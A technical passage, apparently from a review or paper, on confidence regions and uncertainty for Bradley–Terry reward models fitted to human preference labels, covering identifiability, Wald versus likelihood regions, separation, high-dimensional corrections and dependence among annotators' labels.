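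In simulations with 10 comparisons, the method's nominal 90% intervals covered the true values 88.9% of the time, averaged over three tasks. This is expected because the simulations drew the true weights from the prior that the method used, and Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage under their own prior even with no data.

Zhu and colleagues use a ridge term without a prior, but they must assume a bound B on the norm of θ. Their confidence set adds λ to the eigenvalues of the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ and a constant multiple of λB² to the squared radius. They suggest a λ that makes this second term equal to the sampling-error term. With this λ, the half-width in any undetermined direction is √2·CB, where C is their unspecified constant. The width is therefore proportional to B, however large n is.

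### Which ambiguities change the best policy

Skalse and colleagues analyse reward ambiguity in sequential tasks, where an agent moves between states and receives a reward at each step. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, including how noisy their choices are. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward leave the data's distribution unchanged. They then ask which of these changes would alter the optimal policy, the rule for acting that earns the most reward.

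If people make Bradley–Terry choices between arbitrary fragments of behaviour, the choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. Even a constant added to every step's reward is detectable, because it changes the total more for longer fragments. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine less. Suppose each state s is assigned a number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the task's discount factor. Over a complete trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is equal at all the starting states, every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison can detect the change. Comparisons of complete trajectories also don't determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.

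Neither change affects the optimal policy in the same environment, because the first shifts the value of every action available in a state by the same amount and the second alters only the rewards of steps that never happen. In a new environment, however, the agent may take steps that were unreachable before, and their learned rewards are arbitrary.

Noise in people's choices helps identify the reward. If people always pick the option with the higher total, we learn only the order of the totals. Suppose that a safe action earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky action is better on average, at 1.2. Lowering the 3 to 2 preserves the order of the outcomes but reduces that average to 0.8, which makes the safe action better. Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model would reveal the difference, because how often people pick the worse outcome depends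 on the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the reward is easier to identify if people judge behaviour by regret than by the reward collected.

For a language model, a prompt is a starting state and a response completes the trajectory. Skalse and colleagues include comparisons between different starting states, so their undetectable shift is the same for all of them. Comparisons within prompts allow a separate shift b(x) for each prompt. To see its effect on training, take the usual objective, expected reward minus η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The optimal policy is

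π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/η).

Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the right side by the same factor for every response to x, and normalisation removes that factor. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving η. Suppose η is 1 and π_ref gives equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 1. Between these two, the optimal policy produces the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%.

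| Undetectable change to the reward | Highest-scoring response | Policy with a fixed penalty η |
|---|---|---|
| Add an amount that depends only on the prompt | Same | Same |
| Multiply rewards and annotator noise by the same factor | Same | Different |
| Move θ along an undetermined direction v, when all candidate responses have equal v·φ | Same | Same |
| Move θ along v, when v·φ differs between candidates | Can change | Different |

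Tuning η can compensate for an unknown scale, but not for an undetermined weight on a feature that differs between the candidates. Such differences can arise during training even if the original candidates had none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that preferences identify reward differences only within the range the comparisons cover, and reinforcement learning can move a language model towards responses outside it. We can check for this by repeatedly computing the undetermined component of the feature differences between newly generated responses during training.

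## Checking the normal approximation with one-sided outcomes and many parameters

The Wald ellipsoid can be badly wrong even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparisons identify every parameter. It treats the log-likelihood as quadratic over the whole region. This approximation fails when annotators agree almost unanimously on some kind of comparison, or when the reward head has many parameters relative to the number of comparisons.

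### Nearly unanimous labels

In 20 comparisons of the accuracy–length example, one response was more accurate and the other was longer, and annotators chose the more accurate one 12 times. If they had chosen it more often, only the confidence region's extent along θ₁ − θ₂ would change, because the other 400 comparisons depend only on θ₁ + θ₂. The likelihood region contains every θ for which 2[ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ)] is at most 5.99, the 95% quantile of the χ²(2) distribution.

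| Wins out of 20 | Estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ | Wald region | Likelihood region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | −0.71 to 1.52 | −0.70 to 1.60 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.02 to 2.75 | 0.15 to 3.01 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 0.37 to 4.02 | 0.69 to 4.65 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 0.43 to 5.46 | 1.07 to 6.95 |
| 20 | None | None | 1.82 upwards |

At 12 wins the regions barely differ. At 19 wins the Wald region is too low at both ends. It includes 0.43, where 19 or more wins would occur in about 1 in 1,600 datasets, and excludes 6, where annotators would still choose the longer response at least once in about 5% of datasets.

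A coverage simulation can make the Wald region look reliable if it silently drops datasets where the fit fails. Suppose each dataset has 20 labels and annotators choose the accurate response 95% of the time. All 20 labels agree in 36% of datasets, which leaves no finite estimate to centre an ellipsoid on. In the other datasets, the Wald region contains the true weights about 95% of the time. The likelihood region contains them in about 96% of all datasets.

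### The Hauck–Donner effect

To test whether accuracy and length matter equally, we can divide the estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ by its standard error and square the result to get the squared Wald statistic. This statistic falls from 8.69 to 8.24 when the number of wins rises from 18 to 19, although the evidence against equal weights becomes stronger. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the drop in maximum log-likelihood when we require equal weights, rises from 14.7 to 19.8.

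Hauck and Donner described this effect in 1977. The estimate grows by 34% between 18 and 19 wins, but its standard error grows by 38%, because the weight p̂(1 − p̂) drops from 0.09 to 0.0475. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, works out where the decline begins. For a test of a single share against one half, the statistic starts to fall at log-odds of about 2.40, or 92% wins. This turning point is the same at any sample size, because changing the sample size multiplies the statistic by the same factor at every share of wins.

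The effect matters more in higher dimensions. With 20 comparisons, the squared Wald statistic cannot exceed 8.8, while the ellipsoid's cutoff is 9.49 for four parameters and rises with each additional one. If no other comparisons inform θ₁ − θ₂, a Wald ellipsoid for a head with four or more features therefore cannot exclude equal weights. The likelihood-ratio statistic reaches 27.7 when all 20 comparisons are wins, which is enough to exclude equal weights in a head with up to 17 features.

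Yee gives two ways to detect the effect. In a one-parameter model, the squared Wald statistic is less than about three-fifths of the likelihood-ratio statistic once the effect has set in. In the example, the ratio of the two is 0.71 at 17 wins, 0.59 at 18 and 0.42 at 19. For larger models, we can differentiate each estimate's Wald statistic with respect to the estimate. If the statistic shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero, we should distrust the standard error. The R package VGAM implements this test.

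### Separation

At 20 wins out of 20, we can always raise the likelihood by increasing θ₁ − θ₂ while keeping θ₁ + θ₂ fixed. This is a case of separation, which occurs when some direction v satisfies

sᵢ v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison, and sᵢ v·zᵢ > 0 for at least one.

Here v = (1,−1) gives v·z = 0 in the 400 comparisons and v·z = 2 in the 20. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, or complete separation if v·z > 0 in every comparison. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that, when the feature differences have full rank, a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if neither kind of separation occurs. A linear program can check for both.

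Fitting software may give no warning when outcomes are one-sided. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) fits a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. R's standard routine gave the 76ers a strength of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. A Wald test on these numbers finds no evidence of a difference between the two teams, although San Antonio won 13 of its 17 games.

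The same happens in our example. Once θ₁ − θ₂ is large, each Newton step increases it by about 1, and when it reaches 20, its standard error is about 4,900. Weight decay or early stopping would hide the problem, because training would end at a finite θ whose length depends on the penalty or the stopping time.

Despite separation, the estimate of θ₁ + θ₂ is still 1.10, with a standard error of 0.115. The likelihood region also gives a lower limit of 1.82 for θ₁ − θ₂, so annotators choose the accurate response at least 86% of the time when it is the shorter one.

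### A check at the ends of the axes

The Wald region assumes that the weights p(1 − p) stay roughly constant across the region. A quick check is to recompute them at both ends of each axis. With 12 wins in the 20 comparisons, the weight is 0.24 at the estimate and 0.22 and 0.15 at the ends of the long axis, so the region is usable. With 19 wins, the weight is 0.0475 at the estimate, 0.24 at the lower end and 0.004 at the upper end, which is too much variation for the region to be usable.

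We can also evaluate ℓ at these points, as is done with the sum of squares in nonlinear least squares. If the normal approximation is good, twice the drop in ℓ from its maximum should be close to 5.99, but at 19 wins it is 12.9 at the lower end and 3.1 at the upper end.

The joint ellipsoid for a full-sized head will usually fail this check. Within the ellipsoid, the reward gap of a given pair can move by up to √χ²(d) standard errors. The leverages p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢᵀÎ⁻¹zᵢ add up to d, so the standard error for a typical evenly matched training pair is about 2√(d/n). With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.40 and √χ²(d) is 65, so the ellipsoid contains weight vectors that move the pair's reward gap by 26. A quadratic approximation at θ̂ is not useful for such vectors. An interval for that one reward gap extends only 1.96 standard errors, or 0.8, and the approximation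 may still be adequate over that range.

### When parameters are a sizeable fraction of the comparisons

The classical theory holds d fixed while n grows. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) lets both grow in a fixed ratio d/n. It assumes independent normal features and, as in the pairwise comparison model, no intercept.

The results depend on d/n and on the signal strength γ, which is the standard deviation of the true log-odds across observations. For a reward model, this is the standard deviation of the true reward gaps. Each feature in these simulations has variance 1/n. The simulations set γ² to 5, so about 95% of the gaps lie between −4.5 and 4.5.

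| | Classical theory | d/n = 0.1 | d/n = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of a weight of 10 | 10 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate of a zero weight | 2.66 | 3.35 | 4.74 |
| Share of true null hypotheses about one weight that a 5% likelihood-ratio test rejects | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The estimates are too large because a model with many parameters partly fits the noise. It predicts the training labels better than the true parameters would, so maximizing the likelihood pushes its predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The inflation grows with both d/n and γ.

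At d/n = 0.2, a true reward gap of 1 becomes an estimated gap of 1.5 on average, and the predicted preference rises from 73% to 82%. A language model trained on the inflated rewards with a fixed Kullback–Leibler penalty will move further from its reference policy. The inflation does not change which response has the higher reward, but the added noise affects the ordering. *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation with 4,000 observations and 800 features in which the fitted model classified 70% of new cases correctly, compared with 77% for the true parameters.

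The standard errors that software prints reflect only part of the extra variance. For one weight whose true value was zero, Sur and Candès found that the standard errors stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulated datasets, although the true standard deviation was about 4.75. The inflation also shifts the intervals away from the true weights. Their theory implies that, at d/n = 0.2, a nominal 95% Wald interval for a weight of 10 covers it only about 70% of the time.

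A joint region does much worse, because the errors in all directions add up. With 800 parameters, the 95% cutoff for the squared distance between θ̂ and θ, measured with the classical covariance, is 867. The actual squared distance averages more than 2,500, so the ellipsoid almost never contains the true parameters.

When d/n is too high, no finite estimate exists. If the labels are coin flips, separation becomes almost certain in large samples once d/n exceeds ½. A stronger signal lowers this threshold. A head with 4,096 features and fewer than about 8,000 comparisons can therefore fit every label perfectly even if annotators choose at random.

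Joint likelihood regions need more data than intervals for single weights. In *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove that χ²(d) is an accurate approximation for the full likelihood-ratio statistic only if d^1.5/n is small. Their proof covers independent normal features and a true θ of zero. For 4,096 features, d^1.5 is about 262,000, so 100,000 comparisons are too few even though d/n is only 0.04. Sur and Candès cite an older sufficient condition for the joint normal approximation, that d²/n be small, which would take far more than 17 million comparisons.

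Much of the recent theory on Bradley–Terry models concerns high dimension that comes from a growing number of items, each with its own strength, as *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) explains in its literature review. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) adds covariates to such a model. A linear reward head instead has many features and no separate strength for each response, so the theory for logistic regression applies more directly.

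Later work by Zhao, Sur and Candès extends that theory to normal features with any covariance, so the features can be correlated, but heavy tails are still a problem. In *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Zhao and Candès (2022) simulated 4,000 observations with 400 features drawn from a multivariate t distribution. The estimates of one coefficient had a standard deviation of 1.34, while the theory for normal features predicted 1.25 and the classical theory predicted 1.15. Hidden states of language models may not be close to normal, so we should test any correction on labels simulated from the actual feature differences.

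### Correcting estimates and standard errors

Write ρ for d/n and α for the inflation factor. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and let ω/√n be the standard deviation of an estimated weight. Sur and Candès obtain α, ω and an auxiliary number λ from three equations:

ρ²ω² = E[2σ(Q₁) λ²σ(m)²]

0 = E[σ(Q₁) Q₁ λσ(m)]

1 − ρ = E[2σ(Q₁) / (1 + λσ′(m))].

Q₁ and Q₂ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances γ² and α²γ² + ρω², and covariance −αγ². The number m minimises λ log(1 + eᵗ) + (t − Q₂)²/2 over t. The equations have a unique solution exactly when a finite estimate exists in the limit.

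For a new pair with feature difference z, the corrected 95% interval for the reward gap is

θ̂·z/α ± 1.96 ω‖z‖/(α√n).

If the feature differences have covariance Σ, we replace ‖z‖ with √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). To correct a likelihood-ratio test of a few weights, we multiply the chi-squared cutoff by ρω²/λ, which is 1.17 at d/n = 0.1 in the simulations. This correction works for any fixed number of weights, but not for all d weights at once.

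The remaining unknown is γ. The spread of the fitted reward gaps would overestimate it, because inflation and noise both enlarge that spread. Sur and Candès estimate γ with ProbeFrontier, which draws smaller and smaller subsamples until about half of them show separation. It then takes γ to be the signal strength at which separation would begin at that ratio of parameters to observations. In one simulation, this gave an inflation factor of 1.511, compared with a theoretical value of 1.499. However, ProbeFrontier has to solve a linear program for every subsample.

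Yadlowsky and colleagues replace this search with a calculation from a single fit. They approximate the reward gap that each comparison would have had if we had left it out of the fit:

Sᵢ = θ̂·zᵢ − uᵢ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) / (1 − p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)uᵢ), where uᵢ = zᵢᵀÎ⁻¹zᵢ.

We can estimate α²γ² + ρω² by the variance of the Sᵢ, which is enough to solve the three equations. The method takes about as long as fitting the model. Before applying it to preference data, we should randomize the order of the two responses in each pair. Always listing the chosen response first leaves the likelihood unchanged but gives the feature differences a nonzero mean, and the theory requires a mean of zero.

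Replacing the normal approximation with one of the usual forms of the bootstrap makes the problem worse. Resampling comparisons with replacement leaves only about 63% of them distinct, which raises the effective d/n from 0.1 to 0.16. Simulating new labels from θ̂ uses a signal that is already too strong. In a simulation by Zhao and Candès, the true coefficient was 4.78 and the estimates averaged 5.56 across datasets. In one dataset, the two bootstraps produced averages of 8.63 and 8.68.

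The resized bootstrap first shrinks θ̂ towards zero. It chooses the amount of shrinkage so that refitting the model to simulated labels reproduces the spread of reward gaps that the leave-one-out formula gives for the real data. It then simulates labels from the shrunken vector, refits the model many times and measures the inflation and standard deviation directly. This gave an average of 5.54 and a standard deviation of 1.39, close to the true 5.56 and 1.34. The method keeps the observed features, so they don't have to be normal, but it requires a finite initial estimate.

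### Firth's penalty and the choice of region

Firth's penalty, from 1993, guarantees a finite estimate by adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood:

ℓ(θ) + ½ log det I(θ).

As θ goes to infinity, some weights p(1 − p) vanish and the determinant goes to zero, so the penalty outweighs any gain in likelihood. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimate is finite if the feature differences have full rank. Without full rank, the determinant is zero everywhere, so we have to remove the undetermined directions first.

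In the accuracy–length example, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss to each group. At 20 wins, the estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ is therefore log(20.5/0.5) = 3.71. We can build a 95% region around it with the Wald formula or from the drop in the penalised log-likelihood:

| Region for θ₁ − θ₂ | 19 wins | 20 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.43 to 5.46 | None |
| Likelihood | 1.07 to 6.95 | 1.82 upwards |
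| Firth, Wald formula | 0.44 to 4.69 | 0.12 to 7.30 |
| Firth, penalised likelihood | 0.93 to 5.55 | 1.39 to 10.7 |
| Chardon and colleagues | −0.56 to 19.7 | −0.18 upwards |

Firth's penalty does not remove the Hauck–Donner effect. With the Wald formula, the lower limit falls from 0.44 to 0.12 when the last loss becomes a win. The finite upper limits are also a drawback, because, as Kosmidis and Firth point out, the estimate can take only finitely many values for a given set of comparisons, so a large enough true parameter lies outside every possible region. In the example, the Wald interval can never cover a value of 8. Kosmidis and Firth also show that the penalised ellipsoid has a smaller volume than the ordinary one.

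The last row of the table shows the cost of a finite-sample guarantee. Chardon and colleagues prove that the set

ℓ_max − ℓ(θ) ≤ d log(en/d) + log 20

contains the true parameters at least 95% of the time, where ℓ_max is the supremum of the log-likelihood. Unlike the finite-sample sets of Lee and colleagues, it needs no bound on the norm of θ, and it remains valid under separation. But we must fix the comparisons before seeing any labels. In the example the limit is 15.7, compared with 3.0 for the chi-squared approximation, and even 20 wins out of 20 do not exclude equal weights. Chardon and colleagues also show that the factor log(en/d) is unavoidable in the worst case for three or more parameters, although it disappears for normal features.

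For a few named features and many comparisons, the ordinary likelihood region is the best default. It agrees with the Wald ellipsoid when the ellipsoid is accurate, has no Hauck–Donner effect and still gives one-sided limits under separation. The region is convex because the log-likelihood is concave, so we can find an interval for a reward difference h·θ by minimising and maximising h·θ over the region with convex optimisation. Firth's penalty is useful when we also need a finite point estimate. The usual bootstraps help little with one-sided labels. With 19 wins and one loss in the small group, more than a third of the resampled datasets have no loss in that group, so they have no finite estimate.

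When a head has at least a tenth as many parameters as there are comparisons, the chi-squared cutoff is wrong for the likelihood region too. The corrected intervals and the resized bootstrap are then better choices, but they describe only one weight or reward difference at a time, or a small fixed set of them. If no finite estimate exists, a penalty is necessary. Kosmidis and Firth report that Firth's penalty performs about as well as Sur and Candès's correction in simulations with many parameters. *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2023) uses another penalty, for which the estimate exists at any d/n between 0 and 1, and derives adjusted test statistics for it. Ordinary maximum-likelihood software can compute this estimate.

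## Correcting for dependent labels, differing annotators and a wrong preference model

The Wald region uses the Fisher information for both the curvature of the log-likelihood and the variance of the score. The two are equal if the labels are independent and the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct, but human preference data often violate both conditions. Dependent labels usually make the ellipsoid too small. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the ellipsoid is centered on an estimate of a parameter vector whose value depends on which responses the annotators compared.

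### How labels come to depend on one another

The PRISM dataset contains three common kinds of dependence. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models. Up to four models replied to the opening prompt, and the participant scored each reply on a slider. The highest-scoring model then supplied all further replies, two at a time. They collected 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people.

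Each person labels many pairs. Someone who likes long answers more than most people do will, in every conversation, choose the longer answer more often than the fitted model predicts. The comparisons derived from one prompt's scores also constrain one another. Four scored replies give six pairs, but if reply A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Finally, the early scores determine which model writes the later replies, so they influence which pairs exist.

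Annotators can differ greatly. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven trained students each judged the same 60 pairs of short stories, one by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% of pairs and another in 80%. If all seven had shared the same preference probabilities, their rates would have had a standard deviation of at most 6.4 percentage points. In 12 of 18 fitted models, annotators varied more than story pairs did.

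Differences between annotators make labels dependent only when the same person gives several of them. In the theoretical set-up of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), annotators have different reward functions, but each query goes to an annotator drawn at random from the pool. The labels are then independent, and the annotators' differences are part of the noise in each label. A confidence region computed from these labels describes that pool of annotators, which may be a small sample of the public.

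### The sandwich covariance

Write uᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ for the contribution of comparison i to the score, and A for the information matrix I(θ). The approximation

θ̂ − θ ≈ A⁻¹Σuᵢ

came from expanding the score around θ, which did not require independent labels. The covariance of θ̂ is therefore approximately

A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where B = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ).

This is the sandwich covariance, with B between two copies of A⁻¹. If the labels are independent, only the terms with i = j remain in B. If the Bradley–Terry model is also correct, those terms add up to A, and the covariance reduces to the usual A⁻¹.

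For dependent labels, we divide the comparisons into groups that are independent of one another, such as all the labels from one annotator. We then add up the score terms within each group g, using the fitted probabilities:

U_g = Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)zᵢ, summed over the comparisons in g, and B̂ = Σ_g U_gU_gᵀ.

Multiplying out U_gU_gᵀ produces every cross-product within the group, so we don't have to model how the labels depend on one another. The clustered 95% region is

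(θ − θ̂)ᵀÂB̂⁻¹Â(θ − θ̂) ≤ χ²(d),

where Â is the information matrix at θ̂. If every comparison forms its own group, B̂ is Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²zᵢzᵢᵀ. This simpler version allows for a wrong likelihood but not for dependence.

In the accuracy–length example, annotators chose the more accurate response in 12 of the 20 comparisons where the other response was longer. Suppose five people gave four of these labels each, and three of them always chose the more accurate response while the other two always chose the longer one. The residuals add up to 4 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.6 for each of the first three people and −2.4 for each of the other two. The squares of these five totals sum to 19.2, whereas the information formula gives 4.8. The standard error of θ₁ − θ₂ therefore doubles from 0.456 to 0.913, the same as five independent labels would give. If the other 400 labels are independent, the ellipse's long semi-axis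 grows from 0.790 to 1.58.

Dependence can matter even when it is too weak to notice in any one person's labels. Suppose that 1,500 annotators give 28 labels each and that, in some direction of the parameter space, any two score terms from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of each annotator's total is then 1 + 27 × 0.05 = 2.35 times what it would be if the terms were independent, so standard errors are 1.53 times as large. The 42,000 labels provide as much information in that direction as about 17,900 independent ones. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the dependence covers the true value 80% of the time. If the inflation is the same in every direction, a nominal 95% ellipsoid covers the true parameters 72% of the time when there are two parameters and 35% when there are ten.

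A little disagreement between annotators is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. For evenly matched pairs, that correlation means annotators' rates of choosing, say, the longer response have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around 50%. In the short-story study, the median variance between annotators was 0.38 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08.

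With this kind of dependence, recruiting new annotators reduces the standard errors more than asking the same ones for more labels. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 1,500 people would reduce the errors by only 20%, while collecting 28 labels from each of 15,000 people would reduce them by 68%.

### When there are too few annotators

The clustered formula is accurate when there are many groups, regardless of how many labels each group contains. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study in which 65 participants chose between infographic designs, warns that the sandwich estimate can be biased with so few participants and names two alternatives. The cluster jackknife leaves out one participant at a time, refits the model and measures how much the estimates vary. The wild cluster bootstrap randomly multiplies each participant's whole contribution by +1 or −1, which preserves the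 dependence among that participant's labels.

A joint region needs more annotators than a single interval does. With d parameters and G annotators, we can replace the 95th percentile of χ²(d) with d(G − 1)/(G − d) times the 95th percentile of F with d and G − d degrees of freedom, by analogy with Hotelling's test for a multivariate mean. For 20 parameters and 65 annotators, this raises the cutoff from 31.4 to about 51.

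The clustered ellipsoid does not exist if there are at least as many parameters as annotators. B̂ is a sum of G rank-one matrices, and the U_g add up to zero at θ̂, so the rank of B̂ is at most G − 1. With 1,500 annotators and 2,048 features, B̂ has zero variance in at least 549 directions, even if the comparisons identify every weight. We can still compute a clustered standard error for one reward difference, but it is likely to be too small because the fitted model has absorbed part of each annotator's residuals. It is safer to reduce the features to a few dozen before computing a joint region.

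When several people label the same pair, we may have to group the labels by pair as well as by annotator. If the features miss something that makes one response attractive, everyone who sees that pair will deviate from the model in the same direction. We can then add the B̂ grouped by annotator to the B̂ grouped by pair and subtract the B̂ for labels that share both.

Another approach is to model the annotators explicitly. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which introduces a dataset of mental-health questions labelled by clinicians, fits a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator. Such a model pools information across questions and can work with few annotators, but it assumes a distribution for the differences between annotators. The sandwich estimator corrects only the covariance of the parameter estimate.

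### Pairs cut from one ranking

Plackett–Luce is the standard model for rankings. The annotator picks each of the K responses as best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, and so on. The probability that one response ranks above another is then the Bradley–Terry probability. We can therefore split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, and still estimate θ consistently. But the usual covariance formula wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

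Zhu and colleagues derive the correct large-sample covariance of the split estimator. It is the clustered sandwich formula with rankings as groups, so its middle matrix is the covariance of the summed score terms from one ranking. They also point out that fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the complete rankings is more efficient in large samples.

We can work out both effects for the case where all the responses have equal rewards. The variance of the split estimator is then (K + 1)/3 times what the independence formula gives, whatever the features are. Maximum likelihood on complete rankings does only slightly better than splitting:

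| Responses per ranking | Pairs | Factor by which true standard errors exceed the usual ones | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Extra variance compared with fitting complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.15 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.29 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.83 | 10.8 | 14% |

Splitting loses little precision, at least in this case. Using the ordinary standard errors afterwards is the more serious mistake, because with three or more responses they are smaller than even the efficient method's standard errors.

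Splitting rankings seems better under the finite-sample bounds of Zhu and colleagues, because the bound for complete rankings grows with K and the bound for split rankings does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to their loose analysis of the estimator for complete rankings.

If each annotator ranks several sets of responses, we should group the labels by annotator, which also covers the dependence within rankings. Splitting rankings of four responses into pairs would account for about half of the average correlation of 0.05 in the earlier example, even if annotators had identical tastes.

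### Pairs chosen in the light of earlier labels

Clustering does not solve the problem of adaptive collection, where we choose each pair after seeing all the earlier labels. Given those labels, zᵢ is fixed and yᵢ − pᵢ still has mean zero, so the score terms are uncorrelated and there is no extra covariance to estimate. But the information matrix A is random and can depend on the errors in the labels, so A⁻¹Σuᵢ can be biased and far from normal even though the score has mean zero.

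The simplest case is deciding when to stop collecting labels. Suppose annotators are indifferent between two styles, and we compute a 95% interval for the reward difference after each of ten equal batches. If we stop as soon as the interval excludes zero, our final interval will exclude the true value about 19% of the time. Choosing which pairs to label can cause similar errors. If we stop comparing a type of response after it loses a few early comparisons, we never collect the labels that would correct an unlucky start, but we do collect those that would correct a lucky one.

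The normal approximation remains valid if A converges to a predictable value as the data grow, but we would have to show this for the particular selection rule. The finite-sample sets of Lee and colleagues avoid this requirement because their argument allows each pair to depend on earlier labels. But each label must still follow the Bradley–Terry probability given everything that came before, and persistent differences between annotators violate that condition.

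We can also design the collection so that the ordinary theory applies. One way is to choose a batch of pairs using earlier data, fix its size in advance, and compute the region from that batch alone. Another is to choose pairs without using the labels. For example, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing responses whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. This criterion uses only the features, so chance errors in the labels do not affect which pairs come next.

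### A model of annotator reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun treat differences between annotators as differences in reliability. An annotator with traits x, such as age and education, prefers the first response with probability

σ(s(x) θ·z), where s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the traits, and γ is a vector of unknown coefficients. A large s(x) means the annotator nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward. If s(x) is zero, the annotator chooses at random, and if s(x) is negative, the annotator tends to choose the response with the lower reward. The term ψ₀ has no coefficient, which fixes the otherwise ambiguous scale of θ.

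The log-likelihood is concave in θ for fixed γ and in γ for fixed θ, but not in both together. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate gradient steps on θ and γ. They prove that the procedure converges and that the estimates are asymptotically normal if it starts close enough to the true values, θ and γ interact only weakly, and the samples are independent. They also assume that the numbers of parameters stay fixed as n grows.

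Because we have to estimate γ as well, we know less about θ. If we divide the information matrix for both into blocks, the information about θ that remains is

Ĩ = I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

Replacing I_θθ with Ĩ makes the ellipsoid larger in some directions. Suppose one group of annotators has a known reliability of 1 and another has an unknown reliability. We can use the second group's labels to estimate the ratios between the weights, but we can estimate their overall size only from the first group's labels, because a higher reliability in the second group would have the same effect as larger weights.

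Liu, Lu and Sun tested their intervals on simulated data with three reward parameters and two reliability parameters, repeating each simulation 2,000 times. Nominal 95% intervals for the rewards of four prompt–response pairs had coverage between 0.917 and 0.943 at n = 200, about 0.92 at n = 400, and between 0.949 and 0.953 at n = 600. These results support the theory for single intervals, but the simulations did not test a joint region. They also drew a new annotator independently for each comparison, so they cannot show how the intervals behave when each annotator labels many comparisons.

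In the much larger PRISM application, Liu, Lu and Sun kept the first turn of each conversation and turned the scores into 42,306 pairs, with the higher-scored response as the preferred one. They took 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, an open language model, and described the annotators with 38 features. Using only first turns removes the dependence of later replies on earlier scores. But the theory assumes the pairs are independent, and they come from about 8,000 sets of scores by 1,500 people, or roughly five pairs per set and 28 per person.

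The reported intervals for the annotator coefficients are very narrow. The coefficient for ages 55 to 64 is 0.283, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. The one for men is 0.053, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.057, which implies a standard error of about 0.0018. All 28 or so labels from one person share the same traits, so the precision of these coefficients depends mostly on the number of people. Suppose that half of the 1,500 participants were men and that we knew each person's reliability exactly. If reliability varied among people of the same gender with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two groups' averages would still have a standard error of 0.01, nearly six times the published one. The published figure could be right only if that standard deviation were below 0.04, which is hard to believe when the estimated effect of age alone is 0.28.

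The intervals look too narrow even if the labels are independent. In this model, a comparison contributes p(1 − p)(θ·z)² to the information about the coefficient of a trait that the annotator has, which is at most a quarter of the squared reward gap. A standard error of 0.0018 from 42,306 comparisons would therefore require a root-mean-square reward gap of about 5 or more. Liu, Lu and Sun print two example pairs of answers, from another set of prompts, with gaps of 0.02 and 1.5. Unless the gaps in the PRISM data are far larger, dependence is not the only problem with these intervals. The number of parameters is also about 5% of the number of comparisons, which is enough to distort classical estimates and standard errors.

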